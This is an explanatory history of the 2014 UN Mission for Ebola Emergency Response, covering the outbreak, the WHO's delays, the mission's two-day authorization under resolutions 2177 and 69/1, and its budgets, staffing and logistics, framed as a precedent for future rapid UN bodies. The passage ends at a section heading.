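# The 2014 UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response as a precedent for rapid UN crisis bodies

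## The Ebola outbreak and the UN response before September 2014

The United Nations Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER) was a temporary body that the UN set up during the West African Ebola epidemic, and its first emergency health mission. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon announced on 17 September 2014 that he intended to create it. The mission was established two days later and closed on 31 July 2015. From its headquarters in Accra, Ghana, it tried to coordinate the work of UN bodies in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, where almost all the cases occurred. The UN already had a health agency, a disaster-relief office and a standing committee of humanitarian chiefs. The reasons it still needed a new body bear on whether the UN could improvise in the same way again, for instance in an emergency caused by artificial intelligence.

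Ebola spreads through the body fluids of people who already have symptoms, and on average it kills about half of those who fall ill. No licensed vaccine or drug existed in 2014. Health workers stop an outbreak by isolating patients, tracing their contacts and burying the dead without the washing and touching that West African funerals often involve. According to the United Nations' *Protecting humanity from future health crises* (2016), the report of a high-level panel that Ban convened in April 2015, Africa had 24 Ebola outbreaks between 1976 and 2012, the largest of which reached 425 cases. Nearly everyone who assessed the new outbreak in its first months had that record in mind.

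### The outbreak from December 2013 to August 2014

The first known victim, a two-year-old boy named Emile Ouamouno from the Guinean village of Meliandou, died on 28 December 2013. His grandmother sought treatment at the hospital in nearby Guéckédou and infected health workers there, who carried the virus to other villages. In late January 2014 the Guinean authorities sent a team to investigate the deaths, but it missed the cause. Guinea's health ministry called for outside help on 13 March (Kekulé, 2015, *Learning from Ebola Virus*). It turned to the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, and Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity also known as Doctors Without Borders.

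MSF had worked on Ebola outbreaks for 20 years. Its haemorrhagic-fever specialist in Brussels read the Guinean case reports, noticed that patients had hiccups, a typical sign of Ebola, and told colleagues to prepare for it. A team reached Guéckédou on 18 March. Laboratory tests confirmed Ebola on 21 March, and Guinea declared the outbreak the next day, with 49 cases and 29 deaths registered by then.

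MSF and the WHO disagreed early about how serious the outbreak was. On 31 March 2014, after a case appeared in Guinea's capital, Conakry, 650 kilometres from Guéckédou, MSF publicly called the outbreak "unprecedented" because of its geographic spread. According to MSF's *Pushed to the Limit and Beyond* (2015), the WHO's chief spokesperson disputed the word a day later, saying the virus was behaving much as it had in the past.

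New cases dwindled in Guinea and Liberia during April and May, so the WHO seemed to have been right, and MSF withdrew its team from Liberia. But the virus had been spreading undetected in Sierra Leone. Metabiota, a US company helping the government there look for cases, found no Ebola in more than 160 samples. The WHO repeated this finding in its own reports without checking it, which Kekulé regards as the worst mistake of the early response. Sierra Leone confirmed its first case in late May, hundreds more followed within weeks, and the outbreak there revived the epidemic next door.

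MSF raised the alarm again on 21 June, saying that the epidemic was "out of control", with transmission in more than 60 places, and that it could not cope alone. In the Guardian Nigeria's *One year on, MSF slams global Ebola response*, MSF's emergency coordinator recalls arguing at a June meeting of the WHO's outbreak network that help sent at once could still halt the epidemic in Liberia. MSF accused the network of ignoring the plea. Governments were no more receptive. Guinea's president had reportedly complained in May that MSF was spreading panic to raise funds, and Sierra Leone told the WHO in June to count only laboratory-confirmed deaths.

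The following counts of suspected and confirmed cases come from the United Nations high-level panel's chronology. The March figures are for Guinea alone.

| End of month, 2014 | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| March | 112 | 70 |
| April | 239 | 160 |
| May | 383 | 211 |
| June | 779 | 481 |
| July | 1,603 | 887 |
| August | 3,707 | 1,808 |

WHO officials were weighing whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern, a formal alert that the Director-General can issue under the International Health Regulations, a treaty. Some thought a declaration would do harm. *Between Securitisation and Neglect* (Honigsbaum, 2017), a history that draws on internal WHO documents, quotes a June briefing note in which an assistant director-general warned the Director-General, Margaret Chan, that a declaration "could be seen as a hostile act". The affected governments feared travel bans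 and lost trade. Chan also remembered being attacked in 2009 for declaring an emergency over a swine flu that proved mild for most people.

In July the virus was in the capitals of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and on 20 July a traveller carried it by air to Lagos, Nigeria. The first American and Spanish patients flew home for treatment in early August. The WHO's Emergency Committee, which advises on declaring international health emergencies, met by teleconference on 6 and 7 August and unanimously supported a declaration (WHO, 2014). WHO Director-General Margaret Chan declared the emergency on 8 August, four and a half months after Guinea had confirmed the outbreak.

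MSF was a party to this dispute, but the WHO's own reviewers agreed with MSF. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts whom Chan appointed at the request of the WHO's Executive Board, called the delays in declaring the emergency "significant and unjustifiable". Honigsbaum is more forgiving. He argues that by 2014 specialists had come to see Ebola as a neglected disease of remote forests that burned itself out, and that the WHO's procedures for ranking outbreaks reflected that view. An expert from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) returned from Guinea in May believing that cases had peaked. This excuses the WHO's delay in April much better than its delay in July.

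### The projection and the final toll

The best-known figures of the crisis come from *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014), a CDC study published on 23 September, four days after the mission began. It projected 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after a correction for underreporting. Sheridan (2014), in a news report that day, called the higher figure a worst-case scenario, which assumed that nobody would step up the response and that people would not change their behaviour. The modellers calculated the correction factor of 2.5 by comparing the number of hospital beds their model predicted would be in use on 28 August with experts' estimates of the number actually in use.

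Two weeks past its last data, the model's estimate was within 9 per cent of the reported count in each country. Its projections to January were less certain, and Meltzer and colleagues wrote that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months. They also modelled the effect of a response. If about 70 per cent of patients were in treatment units, or at home under conditions that reduced transmission, the epidemic would shrink and end. In one scenario, every 30 days of delay roughly tripled the number of daily cases at the peak.

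The final toll across the three countries was 28,638 cases and 11,316 deaths, according to figures from January 2016. The case count was about a twentieth of the uncorrected projection for just two of those countries. Kekulé, who disputed the forecasts at the time, attributes the difference mainly to villagers learning to avoid the sick, the dead and strangers. The gap is therefore a poor measure of what any outside body achieved. The mission already existed when the projection was published, so the published figure cannot have prompted it, although health experts had by then been warning the UN of exponential spread.

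### Who could have taken charge

The UN is made up of several organizations that answer to different authorities. The General Assembly includes all 193 member states, each with one vote. It controls the budget and sets the assessed contributions that every member must pay, but most of its other resolutions are recommendations. The Security Council has 15 members, including five permanent members that can veto decisions, and it can bind every state in matters of international peace and security. Governments make decisions in both bodies, but neither body runs day-to-day operations.

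The UN Secretariat is the UN's own staff under the Secretary-General, and its work includes managing peacekeeping missions. Funds and programmes such as UNICEF, for children, and the World Food Programme have their own boards and raise their own money. The WHO is one of the specialized agencies, which are legally separate and have their own constitutions, members and budgets. Its Director-General answers to the World Health Assembly, where its member states meet, and has no duty to obey the Secretary-General.

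The UN also had a standing system for coordinating disaster relief. The heads of the main UN and non-UN relief organizations meet in the Inter-Agency Standing Committee, chaired by the Emergency Relief Coordinator, who also runs the Secretariat's Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA). OCHA coordinates the cluster system, which divides relief work into sectors such as health, food or water, each with a lead agency. In 2014 the committee sorted crises into three levels. Country offices could handle a level-one emergency, level two required resources from the wider region, and level three mobilized the whole system, with extra staff and leadership. The Emergency Relief Coordinator, in consultation with the agency heads, decided whether a crisis was level three based on its scale, complexity and urgency, the capacity to deal with it and the risk to the system's reputation.

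The WHO was the obvious body to lead. Its constitution makes it the "directing and coordinating authority on international health work", and it had the experts, but it had little emergency capacity. The United Nations high-level panel found that WHO spending on preparedness, surveillance and outbreak response had fallen from $469 million in 2012–2013 to $228 million in 2014–2015, after donors cut their voluntary contributions. The number of trained emergency specialists in the regional office for Africa had fallen from 12 to 3. Assessed contributions covered less than a quarter of the WHO's budget and none of its response to individual outbreaks, so it had to appeal for funds each time. Director-General Margaret Chan had also broken up the epidemic response unit some years earlier, believing that the WHO should advise governments and leave disease control to them.

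Authority was divided even within the WHO. The Director-General does not directly appoint the regional directors, and under WHO rules the regional office led the response to a serious outbreak while headquarters supported it. In the first months, staff were sometimes unsure who was choosing the team leaders. The WHO sent 38 people to Guinea in March and had 338 in West Africa by December. Its hiring and purchasing rules slowed this growth, and doctors hesitated to go while nobody could guarantee to fly them out if they fell ill. The WHO was also dealing with polio in Syria, a new bird flu in China and an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome.

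The humanitarian system might have filled the gap. But when Chan first briefed the Inter-Agency Standing Committee on Ebola in August, the agency heads concluded that the WHO should lead because this was a health crisis, and they did not declare a level-three emergency. *The Mission to Stop Ebola* (Lupel and Snyder 2017) describes the decision as controversial. The study came from the International Peace Institute, which had also helped Ban's office with its official review. Several agencies already saw a wider crisis of food, schooling and public order. Supporters of a level-three declaration argued that it would have strengthened UN country teams and freed OCHA to handle everything besides medicine.

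The agency heads never declared level three for Ebola, which had few patients compared with other humanitarian crises. The system was also exhausted from handling four level-three emergencies during 2014, in Syria, Iraq, South Sudan and the Central African Republic. According to the United Nations (2016) lessons-learned report, Ban's official review of the mission, the agency heads debated whether relief organizations had the capacity to respond to an outbreak at all. The agencies that saw a general emergency lacked the medical knowledge to lead, and the WHO, which had the knowledge, had not asked for a general response. The WHO's internal grades, the committee's levels and the international health alarm were also separate scales, so raising one did not trigger the others. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel later thought that bringing in the committee earlier might have made a mission unnecessary.

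The remaining option was the Secretariat itself, which had opened a UN Operations and Crisis Centre in 2013. In principle, the centre could have run a response across the whole UN system, but Lupel and Snyder found that it lacked the operational and analytical capacity and the means of oversight to do so.

### Strengthen an old body or build a new one

In August and early September, Ban worked through existing UN bodies. On 12 August he appointed David Nabarro, a physician and long-serving UN official, to coordinate the UN system's work on Ebola. The WHO published a response plan on 27 August, and two days later the presidents of the three countries asked the UN to coordinate international help. On 8 September Ban activated the UN's emergency response mechanism and named a deputy coordinator who would also act as crisis manager. By 14 September the case count had reached 5,335. Ban now had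 to decide whether to keep reinforcing existing bodies or create a new one to respond to Ebola.

There was a reasonable case for reinforcing the existing response rather than creating a new mission. The WHO had the legal mandate and the expertise, and it said it lacked money and logistics, which donors and the World Food Programme could supply. UN teams were working in all three countries, and the clusters were already running in Liberia. The Emergency Relief Coordinator could raise the crisis to level three by a decision alone, and this could have brought in a senior coordinator for the whole region. A new mission would have to find premises and staff and build working relationships during an epidemic. It would also be recruiting from the same small group of people with Ebola experience who were willing to go.

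The case for a new body rested on how existing ones had performed over the previous five months. The WHO's estimate of the money it needed had risen from $71 million in early August to $600 million in early September, and donors had not met it. The cluster system relies on agreement among independent organizations, and members of the Inter-Agency Standing Committee had themselves concluded that an epidemic moving this fast needed direct command. The UN's teams were also organized by country, although the virus was spreading across borders. A mission under the Secretary-General's personal authority could work across all three countries and cover food, transport and security as well as medicine, and it would be hard for donors to overlook.

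The UN had never set up such a mission before. Ban could give orders to a head of mission and to the Secretariat's own staff, but the mission would also depend on epidemiologists from the WHO, which would still answer to the World Health Assembly.

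## How the mission was authorized in two days

Ban needed little permission to set up a new body. He created the mission as head of the Secretariat, and on 19 September 2014 the General Assembly welcomed his plan while keeping control of the money. The mission is often wrongly credited to the Security Council, whose resolution 2177, adopted on 18 September, called Ebola a threat to international peace and security but did not mention the mission. The distinction matters to anyone hoping to create a similar body, because a permanent member can veto a Council resolution but no state can veto a decision of the Secretary-General or the Assembly.

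### The presidents' appeal and the Secretary-General's letters

The presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone wrote to Ban on 29 August. According to the summary in resolution 2177, they wanted "a coordinated international response to end the outbreak" and help for societies and economies hurt by trade and transport restrictions. Ban forwarded their appeal to the Council with a covering note, the United Nations' *Letter dated 15 September 2014 from the Secretary-General* (2014).

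The appeal settled the question of consent, though it did not authorize a mission. The UN Charter, the organization's founding treaty, bars the UN from intervening in essentially domestic matters, except when the Security Council is enforcing peace. A mission concerned with burials and patient care inside three countries therefore needed their governments' consent. In June, WHO officials had worried that those governments would see even an emergency declaration as hostile, but by the end of August their presidents were asking for outside help.

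Ban activated the emergency response mechanism on 8 September, which also required no vote. The mechanism, which the UN had never used before, allowed the operational work of the whole UN system to be run from one place. Ban put Anthony Banbury, a senior Secretariat official, in charge of it as crisis manager. (Resolution 2177 dates the activation to 5 September, but Ban's letters and his 2016 review both give the 8th.) On 17 September, Ban decided that the mechanism was not enough.

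On 17 September, Ban Ki-moon sent the same letter to the presidents of the Assembly and the Council. After consulting Margaret Chan of the WHO and David Nabarro, his Ebola coordinator, he wrote, "I have decided to establish a United Nations Mission" (United Nations, *Identical letters dated 17 September 2014 from the Secretary-General*, 2014). Further down he wrote that he "intend[ed]" to establish it immediately, which describes a plan rather than a decision. Later UN documents are no more consistent; the United Nations lessons-learned report says that he "proposed" the mission. Ban asked both bodies for support, not for permission to create the mission, and promised to submit a report on the required resources for the Assembly's approval.

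Ban cited no article of the Charter. The natural basis is Article 97, which makes the Secretary-General the UN's chief administrative officer and so gives him some freedom to organize his own staff. It gives him no power over the specialized agencies, which may be why he wrote in the letter that he had consulted the heads of the UN agencies, funds and programmes. He said they had all agreed on unity of effort for their Ebola work in West Africa "under the Mission's leadership". He also promised to "reaffirm WHO lead on all health issues" and to choose the head of mission in consultation with Chan, although the head would report directly to Ban.

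The letter gave the mission one purpose, to work with others to stop the outbreak, and five priorities: stopping the spread, treating the infected, ensuring essential services, preserving stability and keeping the disease out of other countries. Ban reserved the option of sending the mission to more countries if their governments asked. He would set up a trust fund for voluntary contributions and make "maximum use" of his existing authority, including over hiring. He would disband the mission once Ebola no longer posed a grave threat to the people of the infected countries.

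### What the Security Council did

The WHO's Director-General has no formal way to put a health crisis before the Security Council, either directly or through the Secretary-General. The Global Observatory, a website of the International Peace Institute, credits the emergency meeting on Ebola to Samantha Power, the US ambassador to the UN. She used the planned reduction of the UN peacekeeping mission in Liberia to raise the outbreak.

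The United States circulated a first draft late on Monday 15 September. Council members held one round of negotiations the next day, and the United States and Russia then talked separately. By 17 September the draft was under a "silence procedure", in which a text stands unless a member objects before a deadline. Security Council Report's *Security Council Meeting and Resolution on Ebola Crisis* (2014), a briefing from an independent group that follows the Council, described the talks as generally smooth, though the question of how to characterise Ebola's effect on international peace and security did come up.

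The Council adopted the resolution unanimously on the afternoon of 18 September. The UN press release *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014) contains the full text. UN resolutions have a preamble, which gives reasons, and numbered operative paragraphs, which contain the action. In the preamble to this one, the Council determines that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak "constitutes a threat to international peace and security".

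That wording resembles Article 39, which opens Chapter VII of the Charter. Under Chapter VII the Council can impose sanctions or authorize force, but it must first determine that something threatens or has broken the peace, or that a state has committed aggression. When the Council means to use these powers, it normally writes "Acting under Chapter VII of the Charter" just before the operative paragraphs. Resolution 2177 makes the required determination but omits that line and imposes no coercive measures. Its operative verbs are mild: "encourages", "calls on", "urges", "commends" and "requests". The Council "decides" only once, in the last of 13 paragraphs, where it keeps the matter on its agenda.

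The Council's requests were mostly practical. It asked states to lift general travel and border restrictions, to send field hospitals, laboratories and aircraft, and to follow the WHO's temporary recommendations. It also asked for medical evacuation arrangements, whose absence had kept doctors from volunteering. These requests did not oblige any government to reopen its border. In the Assembly the next day, Liberia's foreign minister was still objecting to flight bans, and Kenya's representative said only that his government was working to review its own.

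The Council praised the appointments of Nabarro and Banbury and asked the Secretary-General to help speed up the work of UN bodies "in accordance with their respective mandates", but it did not ask for a new body, probably because the first US draft was two days older than Ban's letters. The later confusion is understandable, since Ban announced the mission at the opening of the same meeting and most of the 45 or so speakers who followed approved of it. The UN's own web page on the mission gives both resolutions as the background to its creation.

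In *Secretary-General's Remarks to the Security Council on Ebola*, Ban said the Council had met "only twice before" on the security implications of a public health issue, both times about AIDS (Ban, 2014). Security Council Report counted six public sessions on HIV/AIDS since 2000, starting with an open debate on 10 January of that year, as well as a 2011 debate that covered pandemics. Ban's figure matches the number of earlier health resolutions, 1308 in 2000 and 1983 in 2011. Resolution 2177 was the third, and the first in which the Council declared a health problem to be a threat to international peace and security.

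Sources also disagree about how many states co-sponsored the resolution. The official record lists 134, whose names appear at the top of the draft resolution, S/2014/673 (UN Security Council, 2014). The figure of 130 comes from US diplomats, who used it in the Council and said "about 130" in the Assembly a day later. Either number would have been a record for the Council.

### What the General Assembly did

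While the Council was meeting, the Assembly had its own draft resolution. Its president, Sam Kutesa of Uganda, sent the draft to member states with Ban's letter on 18 September. The Assembly adopted it with some oral changes the following afternoon, at only the third plenary meeting of its new session. The draft did not go through the Main Committees, where states usually negotiate resolutions before the full Assembly considers them.

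The UN General Assembly's Resolution 69/1, *Measures to contain and combat the recent Ebola outbreak in West Africa* (2014), has three operative paragraphs. In the first, the Assembly "[w]elcomes the intention of the Secretary-General to establish" the mission. In the second, it asks him to do whatever is needed for "the prompt execution of his intention" and to report back in detail. In the third, it calls on member states and the UN system to give the mission their full support.

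The Assembly has the power to set up subsidiary bodies and could have written that it "decides to establish" a mission. Instead, it welcomed Ban's intention to establish one, which left the act of creation with him but gave him a request from all the member states to go ahead, which he had lacked. Descriptions of the mission's origin differ in how much weight they give this request. The Global Observatory calls the mission "[c]reated by the Secretary-General and formalized" by the Assembly, while Lupel and Snyder write, also fairly, that Ban established it and the Assembly mandated it.

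Ban depended on the Assembly more heavily for money, because Article 17 of the Charter gives it control of the budget. The Secretary-General can reorganize his staff, but he cannot run a large mission for long without funds that the Assembly approves or donors volunteer. The Assembly knew when it met that the 12 actions in Ban's letter, from tracing patients to supplying fuel, would cost almost $1 billion over six months across the whole response, according to the United Nations' *Gravely Concerned over Ebola Outbreak in West Africa, General Assembly Adopts Resolution*. It endorsed the plan in resolution 69/1 without appropriating any money, and took up the mission's own budget later, using a resource report that Ban issued on 24 September.

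### Which steps a veto could have stopped

Article 18 of the Charter requires a two-thirds majority of members present and voting for "important questions" in the Assembly, including budgetary questions, and a simple majority for other questions. Abstentions do not count as votes. If all 193 members voted yes or no, a budget would need 129 votes in favour, so 65 opponents could block it. In the Council, a substantive resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no permanent member voting against.

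| Step in 2014 | Approval it needed | Open to a veto? |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal, 29 August | The three presidents | No |
| Emergency mechanism, 8 September | The Secretary-General | No |
| Decision to create the mission, 17 September | The Secretary-General | No |
| Resolution 2177, 18 September | Nine Council votes, with no permanent member against | Yes |
| Resolution 69/1, 19 September | A majority in the Assembly, or two-thirds if members treated it as an important question | No |
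| The mission's budget, afterwards | Two-thirds in the Assembly | No |

A veto of resolution 2177 on 18 September would have denied Ban the Security Council's finding of a threat to peace, its appeal to reopen borders and a show of unity, but it would not have stopped the mission. The resolution's 134 co-sponsors made up more than two-thirds of the General Assembly, enough to pass the mission's budget if they had all voted for it.

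A determined great power could still have obstructed the mission in other ways. The Assembly by custom settles budgets by consensus, which gives large contributors more influence than their single vote, and a state willing to veto the resolution might well have fought the budget too. The mission also needed the consent of the governments of Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Ghana, which hosted its headquarters, because neither Ban nor the Assembly could impose it on them without Chapter VII.

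### Why agreement came so quickly

The two days run from Ban's letters to the Assembly's resolution. By then, three weeks had passed since the presidents' appeal, six weeks since the WHO declared an international emergency, and six months since Guinea confirmed the outbreak. The formal stage was fast, but it came after the key governments had made up their minds.

The appeal did much to bring that about. States that dislike outside interference usually object on behalf of the country receiving it, but here the foreign ministers of all three countries thanked everyone in the Council for their help. In the Assembly, Malawi spoke for the African states in favour of the resolution.

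No great power stood to lose anything from the mission, either, because nobody gained from Ebola's spread. Relations between Russia and the United States were poor in September 2014, and Russia had vetoed a draft resolution on Crimea in March, yet the two agreed on the Ebola text within about two days. China told the Assembly that "time means life" and announced another 200 million yuan in aid. Cuba, which had no diplomatic relations with the United States, backed the mission and offered to work with any country.

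The deaths were also impossible to dispute. Ban reported nearly 5,000 cases and more than 2,500 deaths, with cases doubling about every three weeks. Jackson Niamah, who led a team at an MSF treatment centre in Monrovia, told the Council by video link that people were sitting at the centre's gates, "literally begging for their lives". Diplomats did not have to weigh a forecast against the drawbacks of acting, as WHO officials had felt they had to in the spring.

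Ban also had a familiar form to copy, which probably helped. The mission was new as a response to a health emergency, and UN documents stress its novelty, but it had the ordinary parts of a UN peace operation: a Special Representative of the Secretary-General at the top, a headquarters in the field and offices in each country. Member states had approved dozens of such operations, and one was already working in Liberia. The content of the response was largely ready as well. Chan told the Council that the WHO's roadmap of late August contained the most urgent needs and the 12 critical actions that the mission would carry out.

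The resolutions also required very little of governments, which could support resolution 2177 without opening their borders and resolution 69/1 without paying anything. Some speakers recognized this. Elizabeth Cousens of the United States told the Assembly that commitments counted only when delivered. If Ban had submitted the mission's budget to the Assembly along with the mission, two days would hardly have been enough.

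### Whether a disease should count as a security threat

Gian Luca Burci and Jakob Quirin, legal advisers at the WHO, wrote that resolutions 2177 and 69/1 together were arguably "the culmination of a trend towards 'securitization' of global health" at the UN. Securitization means treating a problem as a threat that justifies exceptional measures, rather than as a matter of ordinary policy. Some scholars think securitizing health does harm.

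Critics of describing Ebola as a security threat worry mainly that such language leads people to treat it as a short-term crisis. Honigsbaum reports this argument from the political scientist João Nunes, who says it focuses attention on stopping the present outbreak and away from the poverty, weak health services and environmental conditions that had let the virus remain a problem in parts of Africa for some forty years. Nunes was writing about the WHO's emergency declaration in August, but his argument applies at least as well to the Security Council, which deals mainly with crises. Argentina's representative made a related point during the Council debate, blaming the outbreak on severe global inequality.

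Honigsbaum argues that the image of Ebola as a "hot virus" and a security threat confused people in the affected countries, deepened their distrust of foreign health workers, and at first frightened off the agencies that should have helped. He traces that image mostly to a 1994 American bestseller and to US fears of biological weapons, so the Council can hardly have caused it, though it may have reinforced it.

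The security label does not account for all the troops, money and attention it is usually credited with bringing after health officials had begged for them in vain, because some governments announced help before the Council met or on the same day. President Barack Obama announced a US military operation in Liberia on 16 September, two days before the meeting. The United Kingdom announced its plan for 700 treatment beds in Sierra Leone on the 17th. France's president announced a military hospital in Guinea on the 18th, the day of the resolution. These governments were evidently already alarmed, and the same alarm led to the resolution. The Council may have added pressure on other governments, because many needed to have something to offer in a debate with some 45 speakers.

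There is better evidence that the mission itself drew in help. The United Nations lessons-learned report found that creating it played a "catalytic role" in raising money and staff, and several UN bodies said it made their own fundraising easier. According to a UN summary of their report, the WHO's outside assessors also credited the mission with bringing in high-level political and financial support, though they thought less of its coordination. But the Assembly passed the resolution establishing the mission under an agenda item on global health. It noted resolution 2177 without repeating its security finding, and described Ebola as a "public health crisis" with humanitarian, economic and social consequences. The mission might therefore have attracted the same support without the security finding.

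Honigsbaum's own history supports a stronger reply. Vaccine research received what one virologist called a "shower of funding" after a 1995 outbreak in the Congolese city of Kikwit, when American alarm about the virus was at its height. By 2014 experts had largely reclassified Ebola as a neglected tropical disease, research funding had stalled, and the WHO underestimated the outbreak in Guinea. Once Ebola was no longer treated as a security threat, it was mostly ignored, and the change did not lead anyone to rebuild West African clinics.

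Later events nevertheless fit Nunes's warning about short-term crisis management. Ban's letter had included essential services and stability among the mission's priorities. Within a month, at a planning conference in Accra, UN officials said that a temporary emergency mission had neither the resources nor the expertise for such longer-term work, and they left it to the permanent agencies.

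## Money, staff and the speed of deployment

When the Assembly endorsed the mission on 19 September 2014, Ban had given member states no estimate of the mission's own cost. He covered the first days with $2 million from an allowance for unforeseen expenses, and borrowed people and equipment from UN bodies already in West Africa. The allowance could not have funded the mission for long. It was limited to $8 million, and the Secretariat exceeded that limit by $905,000 during 2014, according to the United Nations yearbook. More money and vehicles arrived within weeks, but specialists came more slowly because of problems that money alone could not solve.

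### Spending before budgeting

Ban sent the Assembly a preliminary budget, A/69/404, on 24 September. He asked for authority to spend up to $49,943,600 by the end of December on the mission and on the office of David Nabarro, whom he had made Special Envoy on Ebola the day before. This kind of authority, which the UN calls a commitment authority, lets the Secretary-General spend up to a ceiling before the Assembly has approved a detailed budget. Member states then cover the cost through their assessed contributions, so the UN doesn't have to wait for voluntary donations.

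The request covered 283 temporary positions, including 93 at the headquarters in Accra and 52 in each of the three affected countries. Those positions accounted for only about $5.7 million. The other $44.3 million was for equipment and running costs, including $9.1 million for air transport, just over $5 million for medical needs and $17.5 million for miscellaneous supplies, services and equipment.

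The Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, a group of experts, examines spending requests before the Assembly votes on them. Secretariat officials told the committee that, because of the urgency, they had been unable to analyse the mission's needs thoroughly or provide full details. In its report of 30 September (United Nations, 2014), the committee nevertheless recommended the whole amount. It asked for a detailed budget later in the year and reserved its position on any similar request for another mission. It also acknowledged the need for speed but insisted that the mission comply with all existing UN rules, which was a difficult requirement for an organization that did not yet have offices.

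The Assembly's budget committee approved the money by consensus, and the full Assembly did so on 9 October, 20 days after endorsing the mission. The WHO had spent August and early September appealing for voluntary donations that did not come. Assessed money was faster because governments only had to agree to pay.

The second request met more resistance. In A/69/590, issued in November, Ban asked for $189.6 million for the period to the end of 2015, with 376 positions in the mission and Nabarro's office. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 25th meeting* (2015), the advisory committee's chair, Carlos Ruiz Massieu, said on 18 December that the proposal lacked the information the Assembly needed for a decision. The committee thought the structure resembled that of a long-term field operation, although the mission had targets for 30, 60 and 90 days. It also thought that too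 many positions were in Accra, and that all three country offices had the same staffing plan despite their different needs. It advised Ban to request only positions he expected to fill.

Togo's representative, speaking for the African Group, supported a budget for the mission but said its top-heavy structure would divert resources from the field to overheads. The larger Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, objected to the number of senior positions and to duplicated work.

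The advisory committee wanted to extend the mission's temporary spending authority until Ban produced a better plan. The Group of 77 and China opposed this and wanted the Assembly to adopt a proper budget, which would have settled the mission's structure. On 29 December the Assembly extended the temporary authority, raising the ceiling to $104.6 million for the period up to June 2015, and expressed regret about the top-heavy structure.

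By March 2015 there were far fewer new cases, and Ban was planning to close the mission. His third budget, A/69/842, came to $88.1 million, less than half the November request for the same period.

| Budget request | Period | Amount requested | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/69/404, September 2014 | To December 2014 | $49.9 million | The Assembly authorized the full amount |
| A/69/590, November 2014 | To December 2015 | $189.6 million | The Assembly authorized $104.6 million to June 2015, including the first $49.9 million |
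| A/69/842, March 2015 | To December 2015 | $88.1 million | The Assembly acted on the revised budget in June 2015 |

The mission and Nabarro's office had spent $63.3 million by 31 March 2015. In the United Nations' *Summary record of the 40th meeting* (2015), the African Group calculates that approving the November request would have made the UN overcharge its members by more than $100 million. The United Nations Board of Auditors, the organization's external auditor, later recorded an additional appropriation of $75.7 million for the mission.

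Ban's own review praised governments for releasing money on the basis of an initial concept and adjusting the amount as the facts changed. The budget history supports him, but the Assembly could risk approving a rough plan because it approved the money in instalments, and its advisers stopped the largest mistake before members paid for it. The advisers had less success with the mission's staffing structure. Ban's March budget abolished ten director-level posts, but in May the African Group and the Group of 77 were still complaining about the number of senior positions.

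### The trust fund and the crisis managers' grants

Assessed contributions paid for the mission, but governments, agencies and charities financed most of the work against Ebola in other ways. According to figures from Nabarro's office, cited by Lupel and Snyder, the whole response had received $5.1 billion by January 2015, and 49 per cent of that had been disbursed. The mission's March budget was less than 2 per cent of the $5.1 billion.

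Some of the voluntary money went through the Ebola Response Multi-Partner Trust Fund, which Nabarro managed. Donors paid into a single pool, and the mission, the WHO, the World Food Programme, UNICEF and other UN bodies could apply for money from it. The head of mission sat on its advisory committee. Relief agencies usually raise money for their own projects, which can leave gaps where no agency has a project that attracts donors. Managers could direct pooled money to these gaps. They could also combine humanitarian and development funds, which was useful in an epidemic that had closed schools and clinics.

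But the trust fund depended on donors, who took time to respond, so it was better suited to expanding the response than to starting it. Lupel and Snyder credit assessed money with making action possible in the first 30 days, when voluntary contributions were still short.

The mission also had a small amount to spend on local needs. Each affected country had an Ebola Crisis Manager, who led the mission's office there and received $1 million for "quick-impact projects". These were small and low-cost, such as setting up a treatment unit where cases were rising, improving surveillance at a border or paying response workers. The crisis managers chose the projects themselves and reported on them afterwards.

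### Borrowed vehicles and aircraft

The Secretariat could move equipment quickly because it was already running peacekeeping missions nearby. The mission in Liberia provided the most help, including transport, engineering and logistics, and those in Côte d'Ivoire and Mali also contributed. Anthony Banbury, whom Ban had promoted from crisis manager to head of mission, knew this system well because he had been assistant secretary-general for field support, the part of the Secretariat that supplies peacekeepers.

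Air transport is one example of this system's advantage. The World Food Programme already ran the UN Humanitarian Air Service in the region, but expanding it would have required more voluntary donations. The Secretariat could activate standby contracts at once and borrow aircraft from peacekeeping missions, so it set up an additional service open to all emergency responders.

The two services coordinated their routes and adopted a single booking process. Specialized agencies could not access the booking system, which made it harder for WHO staff to reserve seats. The services made 2,078 flights up to February 2015 and carried 10,346 passengers, or about five per flight. Some aircraft also carried cargo, so the low average does not necessarily mean the flights were wasteful, but the advisory committee asked Ban to examine the air operation's efficiency.

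Vehicles were especially useful outside the capitals, where epidemiologists needed them to reach affected districts. The mission gave many of its vehicles to partners and worked with governments and donors to set up repair workshops. The World Food Programme supplied fuel, warehouses and additional transport, and raised its own money to do so.

Borrowing from peacekeepers was quick, but it raised the question of who should pay. Member states finance each large peacekeeping mission through a separate account, so lending equipment to the Ebola mission could shift costs from one account to another. The African Group asked Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon for clear information about what the missions in Liberia and Côte d'Ivoire had provided and how they would recover the cost, according to a UN meeting summary.

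The mission had less success as a central buyer. UN agencies had expected it to buy and distribute the supplies they needed to send staff into the field. Other UN bodies soon proved better at this because they already had supply chains for protective clothing and other essential goods. The United Nations lessons-learned report concluded that the planned platform for field deployments never fully materialized.

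### Ten exceptions to the rules

The mission could not have worked at this speed under the ordinary rules for hiring staff, buying goods and disposing of property, so it obtained ten temporary exceptions, called special measures. It had to request them, much as other crisis missions had done, because the UN had no standing exceptions for emergencies. Ban later moved to put permanent measures in place.

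Ban's reviewers called the package vital to rapid deployment. The buying and disposal measures let the mission acquire equipment and then pass it on to partners. The hiring measures helped the mission recruit many people, but the reviewers found that managers could not make full use of them because they had no staffing strategy setting out which skills they needed first.

### Why specialists came slowly

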